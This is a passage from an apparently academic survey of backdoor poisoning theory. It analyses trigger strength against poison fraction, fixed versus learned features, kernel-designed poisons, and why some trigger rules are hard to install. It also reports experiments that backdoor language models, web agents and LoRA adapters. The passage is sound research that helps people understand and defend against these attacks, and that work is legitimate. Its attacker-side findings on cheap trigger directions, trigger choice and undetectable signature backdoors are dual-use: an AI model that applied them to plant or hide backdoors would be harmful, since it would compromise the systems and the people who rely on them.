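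An attacker may not need to find this direction. Suppose a tenth of the eigenvectors have variance 5, the rest have variance 0.01, and λ is 0.5. A random direction has about 90 percent of its squared length in the low-variance part, so the average of 1/(variance + λ), weighted by squared length, is about 1.78, compared with a maximum of 1.96. This is a softer version of Manoj and Blum's random-direction attack.

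### Tests on photographs

The experiments in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* used the aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10, with about 9,600 training images and 2,400 test images. The attacker poisoned 5 percent of the training data by adding a 2 × 2 pixel square to the corner of aeroplane images and relabelling them as cars. The trigger's strength in training took 20 values from 0 to 1.5. Its strength at test time stayed at 0.5, which changes each affected colour value by about 14 percent of the full brightness range. The researchers repeated each experiment 25 times and averaged the results.

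With logistic regression, clean accuracy rose steadily with training strength, while the attack success rate peaked and then fell. Artificial Gaussian data with the same averages and covariance as the photographs gave closely matching curves, and so did the theory. This suggests that averages and covariance are enough to explain how a linear classifier behaves on these images, even though the images are not Gaussian.

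ResNet-18, a deep network that the proofs don't cover, showed the same rise in clean accuracy and the same peak in attack success. The researchers also trained it with triggers along 20 eigenvectors, with training and test strength both at 0.5. The attack worked best in the low-variance directions. This is good evidence that the pattern extends beyond linear models, though it comes from one network and one pair of classes.

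### Small variance is nearly a gap

If the data has zero variance in some direction, its support has a gap there, as in the subspace example. Adding even a little Gaussian variation in every direction closes the gap and gives every patched set positive probability, so the memorization capacity for constant triggers drops to 0 for any hypothesis class.

This change would make little difference to the attacker. In the synthetic example, the highest alignment falls gradually as the variance along the trigger increases, from 0.38 at zero variance to 0.32 at 0.2 and 0.18 at 1.8. The risk bounds behave similarly, because a tiny variance creates only a tiny overlap with a trigger of reasonable length. The rectangle example showed the same thing for data with a limited range.

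Variance reliably measures how nearly empty a direction is only if the data thin out steadily away from the average, as Gaussian data do. Suppose a pixel is dark in 99 percent of ordinary images and at full brightness in the other 1 percent. Half brightness never occurs, so a flexible classifier could learn a rule for it without making any errors on ordinary images. Yet full brightness looks like the better trigger when measured in standard deviations. The pixel's standard deviation is about 0.1 of the brightness range, so full brightness is about 10 standard deviations from the average and half brightness only about 5. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the density falls in every direction.

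A linear classifier also can't learn a rule that applies at half brightness but not at full brightness, because its score can only rise or only fall as the pixel gets brighter. The calculated peak in trigger strength also depends on this linearity, which makes the effect of a test trigger proportional to its length. A network could instead learn a threshold, responding fully to any trigger above it and not at all to a weaker one.

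Both theories also treat the trigger as a fixed vector added to the input. A patch that replaces pixels changes each image by a different amount, and a trigger that warps the image has no single direction. Wang and colleagues note that their inputs could be the features a network extracts, where such a trigger may look more like a constant shift. But training changes those features, and a direction with little variance before training may have a lot afterwards.

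## Fixed features against learned features

A neural network whose features barely change during training has to learn the backdoor using the features it already has. If training does change the features, the network can develop one that responds to the trigger, and a weaker trigger may then be enough.

### Lazy training and feature learning

Let θ stand for all the weights in a network and $\theta_0$ for their random starting values. In lazy training, the weights move so little that a first-order approximation describes the output throughout:

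$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0).$$

The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to each weight. It depends on the input but not on the training data, so it acts as a long list of fixed features, and training only sets how much each one counts. The network can still be a very nonlinear function of its input, but training it amounts to fitting a linear model.

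*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that, with suitable scaling, almost any model can train lazily if its output starts near zero. In a two-layer network, large random starting weights lead to lazy training. The paper's experiments suggest that lazy training is undesirable in practice. Theorists often study it in very wide networks, but according to *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023), it results from how the weights are scaled, not from width itself. Other infinitely wide networks learn features and can perform better.

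In feature learning, training moves the weights far enough to change the features. The trigger-specific filters in Gu and colleagues' digit classifier are probably an example.

### A neuron with one nonlinear feature

Seddik and Seddik compare the two kinds of training in a model small enough to solve exactly. Their quadratic neuron gives each input the score

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u \cdot x)^2 + c$$

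and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. The vector *u* picks out a direction in the input space. The neuron squares the input's coordinate along that direction, and β determines how much the square counts.

The training data form three Gaussian clusters with the same covariance Σ. The attacker takes a fraction π of the source class, adds the trigger α*v* to these examples and changes their label to −1.

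| Cluster | Share of the training set | Average | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source class | (1 − π)/2 | μ | +1 |
| Clean target class | 1/2 | −μ | −1 |
| Poisoned | π/2 | μ + α*v* | −1 |

Since π is a fraction of one class, the poison fraction of the whole training set is π/2. This factor of 2 doesn't affect how the required trigger strength scales.

Distances here are in standard deviations of the noise. Each class average is a distance *S* from the origin, and the trigger has length *A* = α*T*, where $T = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$. Clean accuracy is Φ(*S*), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so *S* = 1.5 gives 93 percent. The results below also assume that, in these units, the trigger is perpendicular to the difference between the class averages.

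With fixed features, the model has no quadratic term, so it is a linear classifier. With a learned feature, *u* points along the trigger. In both cases, the remaining parameters minimise squared error on unlimited data.

### How the poison creates a trigger detector

On clean data, the squared coordinate along the trigger has the same distribution in both classes. It carries no information about the label, so training sets β to 0. The poisoned examples have unusually large squared coordinates and the label −1, which makes β negative. For small π,

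$$\beta \approx -\pi\,\frac{1 + 2S^2}{2(1 + S^2)}\,A^2.$$

The neuron now lowers the score of any input that lies far out along the trigger direction.

A squared feature is more sensitive than a linear feature to a strong trigger. In least squares, a small group of unusual examples changes the weight on a feature roughly in proportion to the group's share of the data, π, times the size of the feature on those examples. The trigger changes the linear coordinate by *A*, so the weight on it is proportional to π*A*. Adding the trigger to a test input changes the score by *A* times that weight, which is proportional to π*A*². The squared coordinate changes by about *A*², so its weight is proportional to π*A*² and its effect on the score to π*A*⁴.

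When π is small and *A* is large, the attack success rates are

$$\text{fixed: } \Phi\Big(\!-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi A^2}{\pi A^2 + 2}\Big), \qquad \text{learned: } \Phi\Big(\!-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi A^4}{\pi A^4 + 4}\Big).$$

As $\pi$ falls, the attacker must therefore increase the trigger strength to keep the same success rate, in proportion to $\pi^{-1/2}$ with fixed features but only $\pi^{-1/4}$ with a learned feature.

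Because the detector squares the coordinate, it responds almost equally to the trigger and to its opposite, −α*v*, which never appeared in training. This opposite is a simple example of an alternative trigger.

### What a smaller poison fraction costs

If the attacker cuts π a hundredfold, the trigger must be 10 times as strong with fixed features, since √100 = 10. With a learned feature, it must be about 3.2 times as strong, the fourth root of 100. The table gives the trigger length, in standard deviations of the noise, needed for 90 percent attack success when *S* = 1.5. The values are calculated from the paper's exact formulas.

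| π | Fixed features | Learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 7.7 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19.4 |
| 0.0001% | 2,507 | 59.7 |

The fourth-root rule holds only in the limit of small π. In the last column, the first hundredfold cut in π multiplies the required length by 2.5 and the second by 3.1.

Clean accuracy hardly changes in either case, because the poison's effects on the two classes cancel to first order. With *S* = 1.5 and π = 1 percent, accuracy falls by about 0.3 percentage points on the source class and rises by about the same amount on the target class.

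Seddik and Seddik suggest that their result could help explain why language models seem to need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the training set. It explains this only in part, because both formulas require a constant fraction of poisoned examples for a trigger of fixed strength, not a constant number. If the number stays the same while the dataset grows a hundredfold, the trigger must still become about three times as strong.

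### Why success levels off without peaking

Even an extremely strong trigger does not work on every input. As the trigger gets stronger, the average score of triggered inputs approaches −1, the attacker's label. Individual scores still vary around this average, because the classifier needs a weight on the real difference between the classes and inputs vary in that direction too. For small π, the standard deviation of the scores is *S*/(1 + *S*²), or about 0.46 when *S* = 1.5. A triggered input escapes if its score is above 0, which is 1/0.46 = 2.17 standard deviations above the average. The ceiling on attack success is therefore

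$$\Phi\Big(\frac{1 + S^2}{S}\Big) = \Phi(2.17) \approx 0.985.$$

The ceiling is the same for fixed and learned features, and its lowest value is 97.7 percent, at *S* = 1. It exists because squared loss penalises scores below −1, which stops training from pushing triggered inputs any further from the boundary.

Unlike in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, attack success here does not peak and then fall, because the test trigger is always as strong as the training trigger. The weights do peak, however. With π = 1 percent, the linear weight on the trigger is largest when *A* is about 14, and the quadratic weight β is largest when *A* is about 4.5. Beyond its peak, β shrinks in proportion to 1/*A*², but the squared coordinate of a triggered test input grows in proportion to *A*², so their product levels off. If the attacker could not make the test trigger stronger, a training trigger that was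 too strong would backfire with a learned feature too, and at a lower strength than with a fixed one.

### Which directions are cheap for the attacker

Seddik and Seddik write that a trigger is "cheaper" along a direction in which the data vary a lot. Their own formulas imply the opposite. Suppose *v* is an eigenvector of Σ with variance $s^2$. Then $\Sigma^{-1}v = v/s^2$, so

$$T = \sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v} = \frac{1}{s}.$$

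*T* is therefore largest where the variance is smallest. The required strength is α = *A*/*T* = *As*, so it rises with the standard deviation. In the case that requires *A* = 7.7, the attacker needs α = 3.9 if the standard deviation along the trigger is 0.5, and α = 15.4 if it is 2. This agrees with the earlier finding that low-variance directions are the most dangerous. The mistake is only in the interpretation and doesn't affect the exponents.

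### How much the result depends on the chosen feature

In their main theorems, Seddik and Seddik set the direction *u* by hand instead of learning it through training. They choose the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger, which assumes that feature learning has already succeeded.

They checked this assumption by training all the parameters together, with *S* = 1.5 and π = 10 percent. The learned direction's response to the trigger was 95 percent of the maximum for a trigger 4 standard deviations long, and 64 percent for one 16 standard deviations long. Attack success was still within 3 percentage points of the best that any direction could achieve. This supports the assumption, though only for a single neuron with unlimited data and a fairly high poison fraction.

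A partly aligned feature can be enough, because the quadratic effect dominates once the alignment exceeds roughly $\pi^{1/4}$ of its maximum. This threshold is 32 percent for π = 1 percent and 10 percent for π = 0.01 percent. A random direction in 784 dimensions typically has an alignment of only about 4 percent, so a neuron whose feature stays at its random starting direction behaves almost like a linear classifier.

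Treating a whole lazy network as linear is harder to justify. A wide network has many random features, and about 308,000 random squared features are enough to build any quadratic function of 784 pixels, including the square of the trigger coordinate. Least squares could find a similar detector without changing the features if it had unlimited data, but with limited data it would have to pick out this one combination from an enormous number of possibilities. Feature learning may therefore help mainly by reducing the data needed to find the detector, a benefit that a theory assuming unlimited data can't measure.

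### Experiments on four datasets

Seddik and Seddik tested the scaling on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from three image collections: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They report that they estimated each pair's averages and covariance, then trained the neuron on 10,000 points drawn from Gaussian clusters with these properties, not on the images. The trigger pointed along the direction of greatest variance, which by the argument above is the hardest direction for the attacker.

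They varied π from 1 to 36 percent and searched for the trigger strength that gave 60 or 90 percent attack success. On all four datasets, the fitted exponents were close to −1/2 for the linear model and −1/4 for the quadratic neuron. The table shows results for π = 1 percent, with the learned feature first and fixed features second.

| Data | Clean accuracy | Attack success, α = 1 | Attack success, α = 5 |
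|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 93% / 93% | 8% / 8% | 70% / 33% |
| MNIST | 97% / 85% | 97% / 15% | 100% / 59% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97% / 94% | 95% / 7% | 99% / 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71% / 66% | 53% / 33% | 99% / 42% |

The theory can't account for the MNIST difference of 97 against 15 percent. It predicts that, at this poison fraction, a learned feature should reduce the trigger strength needed for 60 percent success by a factor of about three. Here the quadratic neuron far exceeds 60 percent at α = 1, while the linear model has not quite reached it at α = 5. Clean accuracy also differs by 12 points, although the theory predicts no difference. On Gaussian clusters with equal covariance, adding a quadratic term can't improve on the best linear classifier, so something else must differ between the two models or their data. The synthetic results are the fairest comparison because the two models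 have equal clean accuracy there.

Seddik and Seddik also trained a neural network with fixed features and with learned features. At every poison fraction they tried, the network could learn the backdoor from a weaker trigger when it learned its features, so the direction of the effect is not unique to the quadratic neuron.

### Backdoors with fixed features

Networks with fixed features can still be very vulnerable. In *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, Hayase and Oh (2022) study kernel regression, which fits a linear model to a fixed list of features using squared loss. The neural tangent kernel uses the gradient from the lazy approximation as its features and measures the similarity of two inputs by the dot product of their gradients.

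Suppose the attacker adds a single poisoned example $x_p$ with label $y_p$. From its feature vector, remove everything that a combination of the clean training examples' features could reproduce, and call the remainder $r_p$. Let $r_a$ be the same remainder for a triggered test input. The poisoned example then changes the test input's score by

$$\frac{r_p \cdot r_a}{\lVert r_p \rVert^2}\,\big(y_p - f(x_p)\big),$$

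where *f* is the model trained on clean data alone. If *f* scores both inputs at about −1 and the attacker's label is +1, the last factor is about 2, so the label flips when the fraction exceeds 1/2.

If there is no remainder, the clean examples already determine the score of $x_p$, and the attacker has no spare capacity to use. Otherwise, a shorter $r_p$ gives the poisoned example more influence. For instance, if the two remainders are equally long and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, the fraction is 0.3 and the attack fails. Halving the training trigger roughly halves $r_p$ and raises the fraction to about 0.6, so the attack succeeds. The attack therefore mainly requires $r_p$ to be short enough to make up for its worst alignment with the triggered test inputs.

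This analysis assumes the features stay fixed, the model fits every training example exactly, and both triggers are small changes to clean training images. The exact fit is crucial because a learner with a weight penalty or limited training time might never fit a very faint trigger.

Hayase and Oh used the kernel to design poisoned images for a network that distinguishes trucks from deer in CIFAR-10, with faint stripes as the test trigger. Ten of these images gave an attack success rate of 72 percent, compared with 21 percent for ten ordinary poisoned images. With 30 images, the rates were 91 and 50 percent.

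They also tested how much the choice of features mattered. The 72 percent result came from images designed with the gradients of a network already trained on clean data. Attack success fell to 11 percent with gradients at the random starting weights, and to 23 percent with the kernel of an infinitely wide network. If training had been lazy, the starting and final gradients would have been nearly the same, and so would the results. Even the trained network's kernel overestimated the attack, predicting 95 percent success for the ten images rather than 72 percent.

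Fixed features can also differ greatly. An example's influence fades quickly with distance in the Laplace kernel but stays strong far away in the neural tangent kernel. Hayase and Oh placed two classes along parallel rows of 201 points each and added a single poisoned point near the middle of one row. The trigger flipped only one test point with the Laplace kernel but all of them with the neural tangent kernel. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) finds that nonlinear kernels, unlike linear ones, allow a backdoor to stay effective without leaving a spectral signature, a statistical trace that some detection methods use.

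### A race between the trigger and the real features

Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, follow how features develop during gradient descent. Their two-layer network takes each input as a set of patches. One patch contains one of *K* equally common features that indicate the label, another contains strong noise, and the rest contain weak noise. The trigger *v* replaces one weak-noise patch and is perpendicular to all *K* features, each of which has length 1.

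Early in training, the network's response *g* to a pattern grows at a rate proportional to

$$(\text{share of examples with the pattern}) \times (\text{length of the pattern})^2 \times g^2.$$

The factor $g^2$ accelerates growth, so a pattern with a small head start can grow much larger than the others. When *m* of the *n* examples are poisoned, learning the trigger takes time proportional to $n/(m\lVert v\rVert^3)$. The extra factor of $\lVert v\rVert$ appears because a longer trigger also produces a stronger response from the random starting weights. Each useful feature occurs in a fraction 1/*K* of the examples and takes time proportional to *K* to learn.

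Li and Liu prove that the network learns both the backdoor and the ordinary task if, along with some technical conditions,

$$m\lVert v\rVert^2 \gg \frac{n}{K}.$$

For example, if 10,000 training examples share 100 useful features, each feature occurs about 100 times. With 100 poisoned examples and a trigger of length 2, the left side is 400 and the right side is 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the network learns the trigger in about an eighth of the time it needs for the useful features.

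The technical conditions are strict. The starting weights must be small, the poison fraction must be close to zero, and the number of dimensions per patch must grow faster than the square of the number of examples. For 10,000 examples, that would mean well over 100 million dimensions, far more than any real image patch has.

This network learns its features, but the condition has the same square-root tradeoff that Seddik and Seddik find for fixed features, so a quarter of the poison requires twice the trigger strength. The condition is only sufficient, so weaker triggers might also work. The fourth-root rule comes from squaring the feature, so it isn't a general law of feature learning. By the same reasoning, a neuron that cubed its feature would need a strength proportional to $\pi^{-1/6}$.

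Li and Liu found some experimental support for the idea of a race. When they trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10 with 5 percent of the data poisoned, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean images during the first five epochs. Trigger strength had a sharp effect on a network that distinguished the digits 0 and 5. With 10 percent of 6,000 images poisoned, a trigger blended in at a quarter of full strength worked less than 1 percent of the time, while one at half strength worked about 99 percent of the time.

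Another of Li and Liu's results does not fit the condition. With 100 poisoned digits in a training set of 10,000, attack success was 79 percent. With 100 in a set of 2,000, it was below 1 percent, even though the poison fraction was five times as high. A likely reason is that they trained for 80 epochs in both cases, so the network trained on the larger set would have had about five times as many weight updates in which to learn the trigger.

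## Trigger rules that training cannot learn

A backdoor can also fail because no efficient training procedure finds the trigger rule, even though the network could represent it. Kaneko turns the argument that poisoning is a form of learning into a theorem and tests it on language models.

### Installation through labels alone

Let $V(x)$ be the trigger rule, equal to 1 if the input $x$ counts as triggered and 0 otherwise. Kaneko calls a training procedure poisoning-based if information about $V$ reaches it only through the labels of a training set

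$$S = \{(x_1, V(x_1)), \dots, (x_m, V(x_m))\},$$

whose inputs are independent random draws from some distribution $D$. In practice, a label of 1 means that the example carries the attacker's response, and a label of 0 means that it carries a normal one. The architecture, the starting weights, the training settings and the random numbers used in training must not depend on $V$.

The attacker can choose $D$ with the rule in mind, for instance so that half of the inputs contain the trigger, and can even run the training themselves. But the backdoor has to work on new inputs from the same $D$.

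Installation succeeds if the model misses at most a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and gives the attacker's response to at most a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs. Both limits matter because a backdoor needs a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy.

### Why installing a rule means learning it

Suppose a procedure called Train installs $V$. Anyone who holds the labelled examples can then predict $V$ on a new input. They train a model on $S$, give it the input, and check whether it produces the attacker's response. If $B$ stands for this check, the prediction is

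$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x).$$

It is wrong only when the model misses a trigger or responds to an input without one, so

$$\Pr[h_S(x) \neq V(x)] \le \varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x) = 1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x) = 0].$$

For example, if half of the inputs are triggered, and the model misses 10 percent of these and responds to 4 percent of the others, 7 percent of the predictions are wrong. This completes the proof, because a method that turns labelled examples into accurate predictions on new inputs is a learning algorithm, and it is efficient if the training is efficient.

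An efficient poisoning procedure can therefore only install rules that some efficient algorithm can learn. If poisoning installs a rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the procedure and get an equally accurate copy. So a poisoned backdoor can't work like a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret can easily produce.

The theorem is best read as a statement about families of rules. Learning becomes hard when the attacker secretly picks one rule from a huge family. A single fixed rule is never hard to learn, because a program could have that rule built in and output it without using the data.

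The formal definition requires both error rates to be below one half, so it leaves out an attacker who would accept a backdoor that works one time in ten. Such a backdoor would still give the defender some information. If the model responds to 10 percent of triggered inputs and 1 percent of others, its average accuracy on the two groups is 54.5 percent, which is better than guessing. For the strongest cryptographic families, no efficient learner should be able to gain even this small advantage.

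### Why a secret key does not help

A message authentication code turns a message and a secret key into a short tag that nobody can forge without the key. An attacker might want a model to misbehave only when a message ends with a valid tag. The model would need the key to check the tag.

Kaneko assumes that the defender can inspect the weights and everything the model receives, so the defender could read a key placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every input. Otherwise the key has to be in the weights, which a poisoner can influence only through labels. The model would have to learn from examples how to tell valid tags from invalid ones, and if it could, the code would be broken.

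### One secret position against sixteen

Kaneko tested the theory on four instruction-tuned language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, mixed with nine times as much ordinary training text. Every trigger rule had the form

$$V_w(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ (w \cdot x \bmod 1024) \ge 512,$$

where *w* is a secret list of 16 multipliers. In the sparse version, one multiplier at a random position is 1 and the rest are 0, so the rule asks only whether the number at that position is at least 512. In the dense version, all 16 multipliers are random. Both versions count about half of all sequences as triggered.

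The models had to answer triggered sequences with a fixed phrase. Accuracy here is the average of the share of triggered sequences that got the phrase and the share of other sequences that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the results with 10,000 triggered training sequences, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Sparse rule, new sequences | Sparse rule, training sequences | Dense rule, new sequences | Dense rule, training sequences |
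|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

For the sparse rule, accuracy on new sequences rose steadily with the number of triggers. In Qwen it was 0.51 with 10 triggers, 0.58 with 100, 0.79 with 1,000 and 0.91 with 10,000. For the dense rule, accuracy stayed between 0.48 and 0.52 in every model at every size.

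Llama responded with the attacker's phrase to 30 percent of the new sequences that satisfied the dense rule and to 30 percent of those that did not. The attack success rate covers only the first group, so on its own it could have been mistaken for evidence of a weak backdoor.

To simulate a defender, Kaneko trained fresh copies of the same models to classify sequences as triggered or not. The copies scored 0.85 to 0.93 on the sparse rule and 0.48 to 0.51 on the dense one. The key was secret in both cases, so secrecy alone does not make a rule hard to reconstruct.

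The experiment can't show that a much larger number of triggers would also fail. Kaneko also doesn't construct weights that compute the dense rule, so the models may fail partly because they can't represent it in the form required. 16 numbers are also too few for the cryptographic guarantee, which applies to much longer secrets. The argument that the dense rule is hard to learn depends on how gradient training works.

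### Memorising poisoned examples

The models reached 0.82 to 0.87 accuracy on the dense rule's training sequences, so they must have memorized the labels of many individual sequences. An attacker could reuse those sequences as passwords but could not produce a new one.

The dense rule's labels were effectively random to these models. An attacker therefore can't tell from a low training error on poisoned examples whether the backdoor works, and has to test it on triggered inputs that were not in the training set.

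Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran this kind of test on a language model with a backdoor triggered by any file path containing a certain company's name. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts worked. The success rate was 92.2 percent for paths from the poisoned text and 92.0 percent for new ones, so the model had learned a general rule about paths.

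### Why parity defeats gradient training

A parity rule depends on whether a secret subset of an input's bits contains an odd number of 1s. With *d* bits there are $2^d$ possible subsets. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) trained a network with one hidden layer of 10*d* units, wide enough to represent every such rule. Accuracy fell as *d* grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

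One reason is that a partly correct parity rule is no more accurate than guessing. For example, the parity of bits 1 and 2 matches the parity of bits 1 and 3 exactly when bits 2 and 3 are equal, which happens half the time for random inputs. The parities of any two different subsets of bits also agree half the time. A network that computed the parity of nine of the ten relevant bits would therefore be no more accurate than one that ignored them all, so accuracy gives training no signal to follow toward the full rule.

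The gradient shows the same thing. Let $p(x)$ be the network's output and $h(x)$ the correct label, +1 or −1. For squared loss, the average gradient over all inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}[p(x)\nabla p(x)] - \mathbb{E}[h(x)\nabla p(x)].$$

Only the second term depends on the secret rule. It measures how well the labels correlate with the change in output that each weight would cause. Since the parities are uncorrelated with one another, they behave like perpendicular axes, and the squared lengths of this term over all $2^d$ rules add up to at most $G^2$, the average squared length of $\nabla p$. The average per rule is therefore at most

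$$\frac{G^2}{2^d}.$$

For 30 bits, the informative part of the gradient typically has a length of at most *G*/32,768. A batch of *b* random examples estimates the gradient with an error of very roughly *G*/√*b*, so each step would need about a billion examples to distinguish the informative part from the error. The bound holds for every architecture, so a larger network does not help.

The bound does not prevent training from learning Kaneko's sparse rule, because there are only 16 candidates. The dense rule has $1024^{16}$, or $2^{160}$, possible keys, and Kaneko notes that this family contains exponentially many rules that are nearly uncorrelated with one another.

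Modern architectures have the same difficulty. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) report in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity for inputs of every length, but a four-layer transformer with a realistic design can. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work showing that transformers still struggle to learn parity, because the loss oscillates strongly near some of the key parameters.

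Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues blame uninformative gradients, not local minima or saddle points. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, agree about local minima but suggest that saddle points can matter. They study tree tensor networks, a simplified model that can represent parity. Under a condition on the size of the weights, this model has no local minima except the best solutions. But training can reach a point where the loss is extremely flat. Within a small distance *r* of that point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times

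$$r^{\,n/2+1},$$

where *n* is the number of bits. For 32 bits and a distance of 0.1, this is $10^{-17}$ times the constant. The two explanations are compatible, since the gradient is tiny wherever the loss is so flat.

Other algorithms can learn parity easily. Each labelled example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, about which bits belong to the subset, and a computer can solve the equations once it has slightly more than *d* random examples. Parity is therefore efficiently learnable, so Kaneko's theorem does not rule it out as a trigger. The obstacle is the victim's gradient training, which a poisoner usually has to rely on.

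### How the hardness depends on the rule and the inputs

Parity rules get harder to learn as they involve more bits. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that gradient descent with some noise, on any architecture, needs $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps to learn a parity of *k* out of *n* bits, so the exponent grows at least in proportion to *k*. In its experiments, many kinds of network came close to this limit. Among 30 bits there are 30 subsets of size 1, 4,060 of size 3 and about 155 million of size 15. A trigger based on the parity of two or three bits may therefore be learnable, but one based on fifteen probably is not.

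How hard a parity is to learn also depends on the inputs. If an input contains a single 1, its label reveals whether that bit belongs to the secret subset. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) studies training data that mix inputs containing few 1s with more balanced ones. It proves that, in some cases, a two-layer network learns a large parity if it sees the inputs with few 1s first, while any fully connected network that gets the same mixture in random order needs more steps. Kaneko's requirement that training and test inputs come from the same distribution matters partly because a rule that is hard to learn from one set of inputs may be much easier to learn from another.

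Conjunctions are easier to learn than parities. Kaneko tested triggers that require all of *k* chosen strings to appear in a text, with *k* from 1 to 10. Every triggered text contains all the strings, while some untriggered texts lack them, so each string is correlated with the label and the classifier can learn them one at a time.

The non-triggered texts included some with up to *k* − 1 of the strings. Kaneko increased the sample size from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps and recorded the size at which the error first fell to 5 percent. The required sample grew with *k* for both attacker and defender, and their medians never differed by more than one step. This comparison is coarse, because one step is a factor of about three.

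Longer conjunctions need more data partly because the data must include near misses for each string. For example, a rule that requires all ten strings and a rule that ignores the tenth disagree only on texts that contain the first nine but not the tenth. If too few texts lack only a given string, training may produce a rule that ignores that string.

In a second test, the defender had to find triggers without knowing the rule. Piccolo, an existing search method, proposed candidate strings, and Kaneko labelled texts by whether the backdoored model gave the attacker's response. For one or two strings, this worked as well as exact labels. For three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data. With ten, most runs did not reach 5 percent error within 10,000 examples.

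### Triggers in natural text

Kaneko also tested three published text backdoors whose triggers are broader than a fixed phrase. Hidden Killer uses a particular sentence structure, StyleBkd uses a writing style, and BITE uses a statistical pattern spread over many words. The table gives averages over the four models with 10,000 triggers.

| Backdoor | Attack success rate | False responses without the trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
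|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | 84% | 12% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| StyleBkd | 76% | 18% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| BITE | 89% | 9% | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The models learned all three rules and applied them to new text, though with many more false responses than a typical backdoor based on a fixed mark. Making the triggers hard for particular detectors to notice did not make them harder to reconstruct from labelled examples.

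Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Malice in Agentland* that a fixed string of random characters can take much more poisoned training data to teach as a trigger than natural language, even though a simple text search can recognise the string. They trained web-browsing agents, which are language models that operate websites, using either a readable description or a string of random-looking identifiers as the trigger.

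| Trigger | Attack success, 5% poison | Attack success, 25% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text, 100 tokens | 98.2% | nearly 100% |
| Natural text, 500 tokens | 90.9% | nearly 100% |
| Random string, 100 tokens | 8.4% | 59.0% |
| Random string, 500 tokens | 0.6% | 67.9% |

With the shorter random string, the extra poison also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 21.6 to 11.4 percent, so its owner would be more likely to notice a problem.

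Boisvert and colleagues suggest that random strings are harder to learn because they lack the linguistic patterns that a language model already knows. More triggers can overcome this difficulty, whereas a thousandfold increase made no difference for the dense modular rule.

A trigger made of common words can be harder to learn than a rarer one. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested a reference to an internet standard and a longer phrase made mostly of common English words. With 25 poisoned examples, the reference averaged 100 percent success and the phrase 79 percent. A rare but meaningful token may be easier to link to the response because it is distinctive. Hu and colleagues report 92.7 percent success for file paths and 10.5 percent for a rare string of symbols. However, the paths were part of the user's request and the symbols were in surrounding material, so the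 difference may not be due to the strings themselves.

The model may also learn a different rule from the one the attacker intended. In the adapter experiments, the backdoor activated on 96 percent of inputs with any reference to the same series of internet standards, but on only 17 percent of those with similar references to other standards. In a different base model, the backdoor depended on the word "per" at the start of the trigger. Prefixes that began with "per" activated it 90 percent of the time, and other prefixes 5 percent. The poisoned examples were consistent with all of these rules, and the training data contained no near misses to rule any of them out, so the base model's existing features helped determine which one it learned.

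### Backdoors that do not enter through labels

Kaneko's result assumes that the defender already has representative labelled examples of the trigger, which access to the weights does not automatically provide. If only one input in a billion is triggered, a defender who checks random inputs will almost certainly never see one. They might get examples from deliberate testing or from investigating an earlier attack. The theorem shows only that, with enough such examples, reconstructing the rule is no harder than installing it was.

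The theorem also applies only to some of the routes by which a trigger rule can enter a model.

| How information about the rule gets in | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | Yes |
| A secret in the model's input, such as the system prompt | Yes, because the defender can read it |
| Training inputs that the attacker optimised using the secret | No |
| Random numbers used in training | No |
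| Weights that the attacker sets directly | No |
| An outside service that the model consults | No |

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use two of the routes the theorem leaves open. They consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client. In their first construction, the company modifies the finished model so that it checks each input for a valid digital signature. If the signature scheme is secure, someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original.

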